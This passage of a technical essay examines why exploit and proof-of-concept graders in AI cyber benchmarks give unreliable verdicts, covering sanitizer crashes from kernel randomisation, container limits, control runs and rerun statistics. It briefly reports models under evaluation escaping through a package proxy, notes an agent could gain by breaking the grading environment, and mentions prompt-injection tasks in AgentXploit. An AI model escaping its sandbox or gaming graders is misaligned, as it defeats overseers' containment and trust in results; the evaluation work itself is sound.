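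Dang had fixed this nine months earlier, in April 2023, by moving the reserved region down to start at 80 TiB, below any address where the program can land. But the compilers in Ubuntu 22.04 did not have the change. On 10 March 2024, GitHub updated the machines that run projects' automated tests, and sanitizer tests started failing in unrelated projects. *Failures in GitHub Actions linux-leaks and linux-asan-ubsan* (Blain, 2024) traced two of the Git project's failing test jobs to the new machine image. Marchand, a maintainer of the networking toolkit DPDK, warned colleagues of "false positive test failures".

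Putting the tests in a container did not help. A Bitcoin cryptography library ran its sanitizer tests in Docker, and a contributor (real-or-random, 2024, in *ci*) tried to set the value back to 28 before the container started. The attempt was denied permission, and the change worked only with administrator rights on the host. The setting also returns to its default when the machine restarts, so the crashes can come back unless someone makes the change permanent.

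Pinning makes this problem last longer. An image from 2022 keeps the old, unfixed sanitizer until someone changes the image. On a host with 32 bits of address randomization, about a quarter of starts will fail.

The effect on verdicts depends on the grader. Suppose each start-up crash looks like an ordinary sanitizer report. A grader that accepts any sanitizer crash would confirm an empty input file in 25% of runs. A differential check would confirm it whenever the vulnerable version crashes at start-up and the fixed version does not, which happens with probability 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. If an agent may submit five times, the empty file has a 65% chance of passing this check at least once. The check would also reject a perfectly reliable PoC in 25% of runs, because the fixed version would crash at start-up. In the blogger's case, the program printed the same error line endlessly instead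 of stopping, so a grader might record a timeout.

Other sanitizers are sensitive to the same setting. In the Ubuntu bug report *ThreadSanitizer*, a user found that the new kernel broke ThreadSanitizer, which detects unsafe sharing of memory between threads, on PCs with Intel-type processors but not on ARM machines. ARVO's project page warns that a bug in MemorySanitizer stops some vulnerabilities from reproducing while address randomisation is on. Whether these PoCs work therefore depends on the host, even though everyone uses the same images.

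LLVM's developers later developed another workaround for the conflict in MemorySanitizer and a related tool. The program checks its memory layout when it starts and, if the layout is incompatible, restarts itself without randomisation. This is harmless for most PoCs, but Docker's default security rules can stop a program from switching randomisation off, so the workaround may fail inside a container.

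### The rest of the host

The processor determines how fast the target runs and which instructions it can use. A program compiled for a recent processor may stop with an "illegal instruction" error on an older one, and a careless grader could count that as a successful attack. Some libraries also choose which version of a routine to use at startup, based on the processor. An overflow that crashes one version might go unnoticed in another that reads memory in larger blocks.

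The clock also comes from the host. SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH fixes the time that build tools record, but doesn't change the time a running program reads. If a web target's image contains a security certificate valid for one year, the target may refuse connections 13 months later, even though no file has changed. The dated Debian archive can have the same problem. Some of its index files expire, and apt then rejects them unless the builder disables the check.

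A network connection can change an otherwise fixed environment. An agent that installs a Python package during its work gets the current version, and an exploit that depends on that package may fail when it is checked again next month. Live package access is also a security risk, as OpenAI (2026) reported in July after models under evaluation broke out through a package proxy. Installing the necessary packages in advance and cutting the connection solves both problems, but the agent then can't install a tool that the builder did not foresee.

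### What a virtual machine adds

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an evaluator can store the kernel and its settings with the target's files. A virtual machine with vm.mmap_rnd_bits set to 28 would have kept working in March 2024 whatever its host was running. The evaluator can also give the virtual machine a fixed amount of memory and, within limits, the same apparent processor on different hosts.

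A virtual machine avoids the restrictions that containers place on programs. *Running LLDB in a container* reports that the debugger LLDB worked on a physical machine and in a virtual machine, but not in a container, because of security restrictions. These restrictions are set when the container is launched, not in the image, so two evaluators using the same image could get different results.

Even in a virtual machine, the physical processor's speed and the load from other jobs can vary between runs. A virtual machine also takes more time and memory than a container because it has to start its own kernel. Restoring a snapshot taken just after start-up would be faster, but the snapshot includes the kernel's randomised address, so every run would use the same layout. For kernel exploits, the evaluator should therefore boot the machine afresh for each run. File-parsing PoCs seldom need a virtual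 machine, and a container with a record of the host's kernel settings is probably enough.

### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processor limits

Memory and processor limits are also launch settings. The best measurement of their effect is Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of the tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

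The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each task. Container software has separate settings for the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary rise in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded. The leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

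Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six configurations, from strict limits at the recommended amounts to no limits at all. The model, the tasks and the software around the agent stayed the same. The results for three of the six show the pattern:

| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
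| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | about 2 points or less, within noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly kept containers from being killed. It hardly changed the score, because most of the agents in those containers were not heading toward a correct solution anyway. Raising them further cut the error rate by only another 1.6 percentage points but increased the success rate by almost 4 points, because agents were now solving tasks with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out.

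One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network. Some models begin by installing several large Python libraries, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The limits therefore affect which model looks better, as well as their scores.

The 6-point gap between the extremes is statistically significant (p < 0.01). The evidence that the first threefold increase does not change the score is weaker. The experiment did not detect a difference (p = 0.40), but it could easily have missed a real gain of a point or two. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but did not rigorously test other companies' models.

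Anthropic also varied memory on 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bug fixes, with ten attempts at each. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory, which fits the lighter demands of those tasks. Anthropic suspects that other conditions matter too, such as network bandwidth and the number of jobs running at once. It noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because the model's servers respond more slowly when busy, but did not measure this.

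Anthropic recommends that benchmark developers specify both the guaranteed allocation and the hard limit, and set them far enough apart to absorb brief peaks but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and matched.

### What transfers to exploit checks

All of these tasks are ordinary programming and command-line work, so the 6 points are not an estimate for exploit benchmarks. The two effects that produce the number also apply at different stages.

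Generous resource limits improve an exploit only while the agent is writing it. An ExploitBench agent can rebuild V8 to add debugging output, which takes a lot of memory. A tight limit would prevent this and might lower the agent's score. Once the agent has saved an exploit, more memory cannot improve the exploit's code.

Killed containers matter at both stages but may do more harm when the grader runs a saved exploit. Most of the killed runs on Terminal-Bench would have failed anyway, but a valid exploit with a trigger rate near 1 would almost always have succeeded. If the grader records killed runs of such an exploit as failures, nearly all of them are false rejections, so container errors in 5.8% of runs would produce a false rejection rate of about 5.8%. Sanitizer builds are more likely to be killed than normal ones because the added checks can multiply a program's memory use.

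A killed run can also become a false confirmation if the grader treats every abnormal exit as a crash. ExploitBench's instructions to the agent exclude exit code 137, for a run that timed out, and code 133, which V8 gives when it runs out of memory or fails an internal check. Linux also produces code 137 when it kills a process for using too much memory, so the evaluator has to check the container's records to tell whether time or memory ran out.

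Anthropic's way of setting limits is easier to apply to exploits than to agents. An evaluator can run a reference exploit under increasingly generous limits and stop when its measured trigger rate no longer rises. These runs don't use a model, so they cost little, and the results can't change because an agent tried a different approach.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method for version 4.0, released in 2026. They ran the tasks with a large surplus of resources and then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. Every task now has the same eight-hour time limit. The leading models rarely or never reach it, which removes most of the effect of a slow host, as in the earlier timeout example. Agent timeouts and errors are less common than in version 3.0, and those that remain are mostly refusals by the model or answers that exceed its maximum length.

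The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks whose instructions, environments or graders were unreliable or badly specified, and removed eight others. Because the benchmark now changes continuously, they use its three-part version number to indicate whether old results are still valid. When the first number changes, for example because the memory limits are different, agents must run the tasks again. When the second changes, only the grader is different, so the old attempts just need to be graded again. When the third changes, old results remain valid.

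An exploit benchmark could adopt this scheme, but if a dependency has already changed version before it is pinned, the evaluator should at least rerun the saved exploits on the pinned target. Terminal-Bench lists "pinning moving dependencies" among the changes that leave old results valid. That is safe if the pin fixes the version that the earlier runs used. Otherwise, some old results may come from a target without the vulnerability, or with a different vulnerability.

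### What AgentXploit leaves open

Even a carefully pinned benchmark has parts that its makers do not control. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 72 vulnerabilities in 12 open-source AI-agent projects, and states what was pinned and what could not be. Each task pins the vulnerable revision, its dependencies, the attacker and target containers, the interface the attacker may use, the timeout and the grader. Before admitting a task, the researchers ran a known exploit against the target.

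Liang and colleagues list three things that can still vary: the language models, which the companies hosting them may change; running times, which infrastructure delays affect; and outside packages or services, which may disappear. They conclude that others can reconstruct the environments and the grading exactly, but should expect to match success rates rather than individual attempts. Exact reconstruction depends on stored images, because if an outside package disappears, nobody can rebuild an environment that needs it from the recipe alone.

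The hosted models are a bigger problem here than in most exploit benchmarks, because in some tasks a model is part of the target. For example, an attack may hide instructions in a document and succeed only if the target's model follows them. If the company hosting that model updates it, the saved attack may stop working even though every container is unchanged. The evaluator can prevent this environment drift only by using a model whose files they can store. The model's output can also vary between runs, so the attack may have a trigger rate below 1 even before any update.

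### The objection to frozen targets

A pinned target becomes less like the software people use over time, because browsers and kernels gain new defences every year. An exploit for a V8 build from 2024 may not work against today's Chrome. Lee and Brumley measure what an agent can do to one fixed build, and they warn against reading their scores as success rates against deployed systems, where the attacker may not know the exact version or the state of memory. Google's v8CTF programme instead targets the V8 version currently deployed, and pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a bug in it.

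Fixed benchmarks can also become outdated because researchers tune their systems to them. Mei and colleagues raise this concern about older, hand-made vulnerability collections, but it applies to any target that stays the same for years. More frequent updates would help.

But without a fixed target, nobody can tell whether agents have improved. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 tasks this year and its successor solves 30 next year. If the targets were updated in between, the extra ten might come from a better agent, or from a library update that made some bugs easier to trigger. New defences could also hide a real improvement. I would therefore keep the target frozen for comparisons over time.

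 That argument covers comparison between agents, not the danger to present-day users, and the two purposes call for different targets.

Magma, a benchmark for fuzzing tools, is meant to serve both by moving old bugs into recent versions of the programs. It began with 118 bugs in seven projects, and the code was adapted by hand. Mei and colleagues automated this process with the tool they used in their ghostpdl experiment. The tool normally picks the version of a program in which the most old bugs still work, but a user can choose a specific recent version and get fewer bugs. The resulting program has known vulnerabilities and up-to-date surroundings, but no such version was ever released.

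An evaluator who has saved the exploits can also keep two targets, one frozen and one refreshed on a published schedule, and run each exploit on both. Scores on the frozen target stay comparable from year to year. An exploit that works there but fails on the refreshed target still counts as a success for the agent, and maintainers learn from the failure that something in the newer software, such as a patch, a new defence or a different memory layout, now blocks the exploit.

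## Telling an invalid exploit from a missed run or a broken environment

A failed exploit run has three possible explanations. The exploit may be invalid and never work. It may be valid but have missed this time, as exploits for race conditions often do. Or the environment may be broken, so that even a valid exploit would fail.

### What a pass-or-fail verdict hides

Suppose a grader runs 1,000 exploits once each. Of these, 600 are valid with a trigger rate of 0.7, the other 400 are invalid, and the environment is broken in 5% of runs. On average, the grader will see 601 failures:

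- 380 invalid exploits that failed in a working environment
- 171 valid exploits that missed
- 50 runs in a broken environment, 30 of them with valid exploits.

If the only verdicts are pass and fail, the grader rejects all 601, and a third of those rejections are wrong. A fail verdict also doesn't indicate what to do next. An invalid exploit needs a new idea from the agent, a missed run needs another run, and a broken environment needs a repair. Running a valid exploit 50 times in a broken environment produces 50 failures, which look like strong evidence against the exploit.

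The inconclusive verdict is for runs in which a valid exploit would probably have failed too. It should apply when the target never started, the grader crashed or hung before it could read the result (as Bulanek says happened on CVE-Bench), or a control run failed. Software can detect all three conditions. A failed run alone should not trigger the verdict, because then no invalid exploit would ever be rejected.

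If inconclusive runs are left out of the score, an agent that cannot solve a task does better by breaking the environment than by submitting a useless exploit. The grader should therefore rerun the exploit in a fresh environment. If the same exploit keeps breaking the grader while the control runs pass, a person has to review it.

### Control runs, step by step

A full set of controls takes four steps:

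1. Start a fresh copy of the target and run an exploit already known to work. If it fails, stop and return "inconclusive".
2. Start another fresh copy and run a harmless input, such as an ordinary picture for an image-processing program. The grader should record no success.
3. Start another fresh copy and run the submitted exploit.
4. Start another fresh copy and run the known exploit again.

The fresh copies keep the known exploit's effects from influencing the submission. The last step detects anything that broke during the check, such as a full disk or an expired certificate, but it can miss a fault that lasts only a few seconds. To save time, an evaluator could run the controls once for every 20 submissions. If a control then fails, every failed submission since the last control that passed becomes inconclusive.

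The known exploit guards against false rejections, and the harmless input guards against false confirmations. The control results determine how to read the submission's result:

| Known exploit | Harmless input | Submission | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | No effect | Works | Confirmed |
| Works | No effect | Fails | Rejected, after enough reruns |
| Fails | No effect | Fails | Inconclusive |
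| Fails | No effect | Works | Confirmed, but the control needs attention |
| Works | Recorded as a success | Works | Inconclusive |

In the fourth row, the submission had an effect that the harmless input did not. A broken environment can easily cause a failure, but it rarely causes this kind of difference between the two inputs.

A single harmless run may not reveal a broken environment. During the 2024 sanitizer problem, about one start in four crashed regardless of the input, so one harmless run would have missed the problem about 75% of the time. Ten harmless runs would have revealed it about 94% of the time.

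A control must also use the same signal and the same kind of build as the submission.

### CyberGym's one-time check

When Wang and colleagues built CyberGym, they ran each task's reference PoC on the vulnerable and fixed versions and kept the task only if the vulnerability reproduced. The run on the vulnerable version is a control with a known exploit. The run on the fixed version works somewhat like a control with a harmless input, because a crash there would mean that the fix was wrong or that something else was crashing the program.

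This check removes tasks that were broken from the start, but it can't detect later drift. If a task passed in 2025 and a new kernel setting on the evaluator's host breaks its sanitizer in 2026, every agent will fail the task even though the old result still shows a pass. The researchers also ran the check on their own machines, and other evaluators use different ones.

Repeating the control run takes little compute because a reference PoC needs no language model. An evaluator could run all 1,507 reference PoCs just before and after testing an agent. Wang and colleagues record the crash trace that each reference PoC produces, because they give it to agents in an easier version of the task. An evaluator can compare a later control run with that trace to see whether the program still crashes in the same place.

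Some failures in such a sweep would happen by chance. If every reference PoC worked 99% of the time, about 15 of the 1,507 would fail even in a working environment, so the evaluator should rerun the failures before concluding that the environment is broken.

### When the control run can miss

A failed control is much more likely to be due to chance if the known exploit used as the control depends on a race. Suppose the exploit triggers 70% of the time in a working environment, and the environment is broken 5% of the time. One failure then raises the probability that the environment is broken to only 15%, because a miss is a far more common cause. If the exploit triggered 99.9% of the time, one failure would raise that probability to 98%.

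Requiring the race exploit to work both before and after the submission would make things worse. Even in a working environment, both runs succeed only 49% of the time, so about half of all checks would be inconclusive.

The evaluator can instead allow the control four tries and accept any success. If the control exploit triggers with probability 0.7 in a working environment, all four tries miss less than 1% of the time. But this check often misses partial drift. If a slower host cuts the trigger rate to 0.2, the control still passes 59% of the time, even though a single run of a similar race exploit from an agent would now usually fail.

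Another possible control is a bug in the same target that crashes it every time. This is a good test of whether the target starts and the sanitizer reports errors, but it doesn't test timing. It would pass on a single-core host, for example, where a race that needs two cores could never occur. For a race, it is best to use both this control and a race control. If the reliable control fails, the environment is broken. If only the race control fails, the evaluator needs more runs to find out why.

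### Wrong records in OSS-Fuzz

OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, usually rebuilds each project daily and runs the recorded PoCs on the new build. If a PoC no longer crashes the program, OSS-Fuzz marks the bug as fixed. But the bug may still be there, because the PoC may have failed by chance on that run, or a change to the build may have kept it from reaching the bug.

Mei and colleagues classed 1,519 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records (14.5%) as false positives, though the introduction to their paper gives 1,518. They were investigating bugs that ARVO had failed to reproduce even though it could build the software. Either the vulnerable version did not crash or the supposedly fixed version still did. Nearly half of these failures came from wrong records. As a control, they reran OSS-Fuzz's archived programs, the same files that the recorded PoCs had once crashed.

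They describe three causes, which only partly involve the environment:

- **Some crashes do not occur consistently, although OSS-Fuzz labelled them as reproducible.** The reason may be a race, in which case the PoC is valid and sometimes misses, or a fault inside OSS-Fuzz, which is an environment problem.
- **Some fixes lie outside the range of commits that OSS-Fuzz identified.** The crash is real, but the record points to the wrong change.
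- **Some bugs were never fixed.** More than 300 bugs marked as fixed still crashed the latest version of the software.

The wrong "fixed" labels probably have more than one cause. A race condition could have failed to trigger during the check, or a change to the build could have hidden the bug, which would be an environment problem. Mei and colleagues do not say how often each happened, so the 14.5% figure does not measure how often environments break.

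In one case, OSS-Fuzz credited the fix of a heap buffer overflow to a commit that only edited a README file. That edit could not have fixed the bug, so the crash must have stopped for some other reason. The real fix, which corrected the size of a memory copy, came nearly two years later. Until then, the bug was listed as resolved and attackers could find the PoC in the record.

If the version recorded as fixed still contains the bug, a valid exploit crashes both versions and a grader's differential check rejects it. CyberGym runs each reference PoC on the fixed version, which would catch this error.

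### Findings without a reference exploit

In open-ended detection, the evaluator has no known exploit for the bug the agent reports. The evaluator can use several substitutes, but each provides only part of the answer.

In an internal Anthropic evaluation, also named OSS-Fuzz, a model looks for new vulnerabilities in fully patched software. The evaluation covers about 830 fuzzing entry points (places where a test feeds input into a program), all with known crashing inputs. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks, the model scored above zero in 78.7% of trials. A zero in the rest could mean that the model found nothing, that its input missed, or that the entry point did not work.

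The known crashing inputs could help tell these cases apart, though Anthropic does not say it uses them this way. If they no longer crash the patched build, the evaluator would have to run them on an older build made with the same tools. A crash there would show that the host and the sanitizer work, but not that the patched build works. The test is more informative if the known bug is similar to the reported one, for example if both are use-after-free errors reachable from the same entry point.

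Comparing crash reports can help distinguish an unreliable exploit from a broken environment. Suppose an exploit crashes the target in two of ten runs. If both reports show the same type of error in the same function, the exploit probably triggers a real bug, but only occasionally. If one crash happens during start-up and the other somewhere unrelated, the environment is a more likely cause. This method needs at least two crashes, so it can't help with an exploit that has failed every time.

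Different sanitizer reports can come from the same bug. Mei and colleagues set aside 1,550 ARVO cases as duplicates, for example because one patch had fixed several crashes. A report may also omit the faulty code. Only 54% of the patches in ARVO changed a function that appeared in the sanitizer's report. Comparing the reports with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the agent's explanation of the bug.

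OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a change to the grading of SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of browser and kernel bugs. The public grader could not accurately trace a crash to the source files that contained the intended bug, so OpenAI added a second agent that reviews the first agent's work and checks whether repairing those files stops the PoC.

Open-ended findings come without a fixed version, but the same test can supply one. A grader that runs it only once repeats OSS-Fuzz's mistake. If the exploit triggers in 70% of runs, a repair that does nothing will appear to work 30% of the time.

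If an exploit fails on one machine but works on a second, it is valid, and the evaluator can look for differences between the hosts. If it fails on both, that is weaker evidence of an invalid exploit than it seems, because both machines may run the same faulty image or have the same kernel setting.

The evaluator also has to know which machine each run used. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a bug in a test where a model tries to make a small language model train faster. The test's virtual machines could run on several types of processor, and the type affected the measured speed. Anthropic fixed the processor configuration and repeated the evaluation with about 30 trials per model. The new results ranged from 0.5% below the published values to 59% above. Chance may explain part of that. A speed test is also more sensitive to the processor than most PoCs, but a race exploit could easily be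 just as sensitive.

A known bug is the best substitute to start with, because testing it takes little effort and detects complete breakdowns. A second machine is worth using when the agent's log contains a crash that the grader cannot reproduce. If the controls pass and repeated runs on both machines fail, the grader can reject the submission. Rejection means the agent has not demonstrated the bug, which may still exist.

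### Tasks that evaluators cannot run

Sometimes the environment fails for a whole task, and the evaluator has to decide how to handle that task. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 software bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

Cyber evaluations have lost a larger share of their tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges because of "infrastructure challenges porting the eval". Two months later, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gave the same number and reason. OpenAI lists the kinds of application it covered but does not name the six missing challenges.

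Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a collection of tasks from hacking competitions, citing infrastructure as the reason for omitting the other five. The model solved all 35 in all ten trials. In the same system card, Anthropic warns that scores for older models may differ from those it published earlier, because it found successful submissions that the grader had marked as incorrect. Running a known solution through the grader is a good way to find such errors.

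Leaving out a task that cannot run is fairer than counting it as a failure, but the score then covers a smaller benchmark. If six of 40 challenges cannot run and a model solves 30 of the other 34, it scores 88%, but its score on all 40 could be anywhere from 75% to 90%. The missing tasks are probably not a random sample, since applications with databases and several services are harder to set up. Such applications may also be harder to attack, though nobody can tell from the published scores.

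Some evaluators remove broken tasks during selection. OpenAI selected its own hacking challenges only if they came with a working environment, so the number that failed this test never appears next to a score. Other broken tasks stay in use for a while. OpenAI stopped using an evaluation of research debugging partly because some of its problems "were not solvable under test conditions". Until then, failing one of those problems had looked like a lack of ability.

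Epoch AI usually clears all errors before it publishes a score. It made an exception in an experiment that compared companies hosting the same models, where it retried each question up to three times and then counted any remaining error as a failure. That makes sense when the experiment measures the host's reliability. An exploit benchmark is supposed to measure the agent, so the evaluator should repair the environment and repeat the run whenever possible.

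If a broken task can't be repaired, evaluators should drop it for every model. Anthropic did this in a test of whether an attacking model can get help with cyberattacks from a model with safeguards. A new sandbox broke two tasks, so Anthropic removed them, added seven others and reran the whole test on four models.

Without such a rerun, removing tasks can change a score even though the model is the same. OpenAI's cyber range, a simulated network for testing longer attacks, had 15 scenarios in the GPT-5.4 card and 13 in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. OpenAI gives no reason for the change, which may have nothing to do with infrastructure. GPT-5.4 Thinking had passed both of the missing scenarios, so its pass rate fell from 73% to 69%. Readers can work this out only because OpenAI lists the scenarios by name. Naming the six missing challenges in CVE-Bench would be just as useful.

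## How many reruns to make, and how to turn them into a verdict

When the control runs pass and the submitted exploit fails, the evaluator has to decide how many times to rerun the exploit before rejecting it. That number depends on the rule for combining the results of several runs into one verdict. For example, an exploit that succeeds in three of ten runs is confirmed under one common rule and rejected under two others.

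### Any success, a majority, or all

Suppose a grader runs an exploit *n* times, each time on a fresh copy of the target, and each run succeeds independently with probability *p*, the trigger rate. The probability of a confirmed verdict is then:

- **Any success:** 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, because the grader rejects the exploit only if all *n* runs fail.
- **All runs:** *p*^*n*.
- **Majority:** the sum of C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs succeed. For three runs this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

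With three runs, the rules give very different answers for the same exploit:

| Trigger rate | Any success | Majority | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.972 | 0.729 |

The rules still disagree when there are many runs. As *n* grows, the any-success rule eventually confirms every exploit that ever works, the majority rule confirms those with a trigger rate above one half, and the all-runs rule confirms only those that never fail. An exploit with a trigger rate of 0.3 passes a majority of three runs 22% of the time, but a majority of nine only 10% of the time. Someone who adds runs to be fairer to intermittent exploits, but keeps the majority rule, makes those with a trigger rate below one half less likely to be confirmed.

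*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI* (Alimoğlu, 2026) reached a similar result for a different kind of check, finding that extra runs reduce errors due to chance but can't correct a badly chosen threshold. It tested a way to find out whether an untrusted computer really produced the AI output it reported. The checker repeats the computation several times, measures how far each new output is from the reported one, and accepts the report if the median distance is below a threshold. (With pass-or-fail results and an odd number of runs, the median is the same as the majority.) With five repeats and a fixed threshold, fabricated answers were accepted in 27 of 29 trials. More repeats did not help, because the fabrications were close enough to honest answers to fall inside the threshold. Setting a separate threshold for each execution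 caught 19 of the 29. With that method, going from three repeats to five cut wrongly rejected honest answers from 3 of 15 to none.

### How many runs a rare trigger needs

An exploit that works 10% of the time misses *n* runs in a row with probability 0.9^*n*. After 28 runs this is still 5.2%, and after 29 it is 4.7%, so an evaluator needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. The number rises quickly as the trigger rate falls:

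| Trigger rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |

When an exploit triggers at a low rate, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it trigger at least once is about 3 divided by that rate. Syzbot tests each kernel revision ten times and treats any crash as a positive result, which would catch a bug that triggers in 10% of runs about 65% of the time.

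By the same calculation, if an exploit fails all 29 runs, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its trigger rate is below 10%. Ten failures in ten runs only show that the rate is below 26%, at the same confidence. No number of failures shows that the rate is zero, so a "rejected" verdict should include the number of runs.

For a PoC that crashes a file parser within a second, 29 runs take less than half a minute. For a kernel exploit that needs a minute to boot the machine and ten minutes to race, they would take more than five hours. Running all 29 at once would be quicker, but the copies would compete for the same processor cores, which can change the trigger rate.

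### Runs on one busy host

The figure of 29 assumes the runs are independent. On a shared host they often are not, because a neighbouring job that disturbs one run will probably disturb the next.

Suppose an exploit works 19% of the time on a quiet host and 1% of the time on a busy one, and the host is busy half the time. The average trigger rate is then 10%. If the evaluator spreads 29 runs over many separate occasions, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. If all 29 run back to back, they may fall entirely within a quiet spell, where the chance is 99.8%, or a busy spell, where it is 25%, for an average of only 63%. The assumed difference between quiet and busy hosts is small compared with the largest drop that Zeng and colleagues measured under load.

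Spreading the runs over several hours or several hosts makes them more independent, although different hosts may have different trigger rates. An evaluator who uses several hosts should record each host's results as well as the total, because an overall success rate of 45% could come from one host with nine successes in ten runs and another with none in ten.

### When an invalid exploit succeeds by accident

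Each extra run also gives an invalid exploit another chance to look successful. Suppose a useless input appears to work in 1% of runs, perhaps because another service on the machine occasionally crashes. Under the any-success rule, the false confirmation rate rises from 1% with a single run to 25% with 29 runs.

Requiring two successes in the 29 runs lowers the useless input's chance of passing to about 3%. It also lowers the chance of confirming a valid exploit with a 10% trigger rate from 95% to 80%. Making 46 runs restores the 95%, but the useless input then passes 8% of the time.

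A grader's strictness should therefore depend on the success signal. Capturing a secret flag once is enough to show that something real happened. A crash is weaker evidence, so a grader that accepts one crash in 29 runs should at least check that the crash report fits the claimed bug.

### Intermittent crashes in a differential check

A differential check filters out an unrelated bug that crashes both versions every time. If the bug crashes them only sometimes, it may by chance crash the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

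Suppose an exploit misses the patched bug but triggers an unrelated one, present in both versions, with probability *q* = 0.3. The grader makes *n* runs on each version, and confirms the exploit if it sees at least one crash before the patch and none after. The probability of a false confirmation is

(1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*) × (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Runs on each version | Probability of false confirmation |
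|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.03 |

Two runs produce a larger error than one because the chance of a crash on the vulnerable version rises from 0.30 to 0.51, while the chance that the fixed version does not crash falls only from 0.70 to 0.49. The error is largest when the chance of at least one crash across the runs is 0.50, and it shrinks as that chance rises further.

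For a rarer bug, the false confirmation rate peaks at a higher number of runs. If the unrelated bug triggers 5% of the time, the rate is about 5% with one run on each version and 24% with ten. The evaluator would need 68 runs on each version to bring it below 3%. Making ten runs for everything would therefore protect against the bug in the table but make false confirmations from this one much more likely than a single run would.

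Unequal numbers of runs work better. With one run on the vulnerable version and ten on the fixed one, the bug with *q* = 0.3 passes less than 1% of the time. If the patch works, the extra runs don't make a valid exploit more likely to fail the check, because the exploit never crashes the fixed version. But they make the check very sensitive to a broken environment, so the control runs have to pass first. During the 2024 sanitizer problem, when about a quarter of program starts crashed on some hosts, ten runs on the fixed version would have rejected 94% of valid exploits.

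The evaluator can also require a clear difference between the two versions. If the exploit crashes the vulnerable version in three of ten runs and the fixed version in none of ten, the evidence is weak, because all three crashes would occur on the vulnerable version 11% of the time even if the patch made no difference. With five crashes, that probability falls to 1.6%. Requiring at least four crashes against none reduces the false confirmation rate for the bug with *q* = 0.3 to about 1%. It also rejects many valid intermittent exploits, since one with a trigger rate of 0.3 would pass only 35% of the time, compared with 97% if one crash were enough.

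### ExploitBench: three rounds must agree

ExploitBench uses a form of the all-runs rule. It scores an agent on 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code in V8 to executing arbitrary code. When the agent asks for a grade, the grader runs its submission in three rounds. Each round changes the addresses and secret values that the exploit must find, and the grader credits a capability only if the submission demonstrates it in all three.

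The rule mainly targets hard-coded addresses, which may be right in one round but not in the next. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with hard-coded addresses in the benchmark's main experiment, and none earned credit through those addresses. They accept that the rule "does undercredit a flaky exploit" and call this intentional, because they want an exploit to be reliable in the environment where it is tested.

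The grader is much more lenient than the rule suggests, however, because the agent may ask for a grade as often as it likes and keeps every capability it has ever earned. Lee and Brumley allow this so that an agent can test the parts of an exploit separately before combining them. It also lets an agent resubmit an unreliable exploit until it passes. An exploit with a trigger rate of 0.8 passes one call with probability 0.8³, or 51%, and at least one of five calls with probability 97%:

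| Trigger rate | One grading call | At least one of 5 | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 51% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 49% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 13% | 42% |

An agent passes if any one call to the grader succeeds, and a call succeeds only if every run in it does. Each call uses one of the agent's 300 turns and carries no other penalty. Lee and Brumley considered the risk that repeated calls might leak information, so the grader returns no diagnostic messages and picks new random values each time. These measures stop an agent from learning the answers, but it can still pass by chance.

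Unlimited calls can also bring back false confirmations. To earn credit for a crash, a submission must cause a memory fault in the vulnerable version while the fixed version exits cleanly. If each of the three rounds includes this comparison, the unrelated bug with *q* = 0.3 passes all of them with probability 0.21³, or 0.9%. Over 50 calls, the probability that it passes at least once rises to 37%.

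Lee and Brumley seem to contradict the three-round rule when they write that a capability must pass every round, "and rounds are combined by union". Taken literally, a union would credit a capability that passed at least one round, and an exploit with a trigger rate of 0.1 would pass a call 27% of the time instead of 0.1%. The literal reading is probably wrong, because they state the unanimity rule in several other places and defend its effect on flaky exploits. "Union" more likely refers to how the grader accumulates credits over separate calls, or how it merges the results of its separate tests for coverage, crashes and later stages of an exploit. Anyone comparing this benchmark's scores with another's should check its open-source code to confirm which rule it applies.

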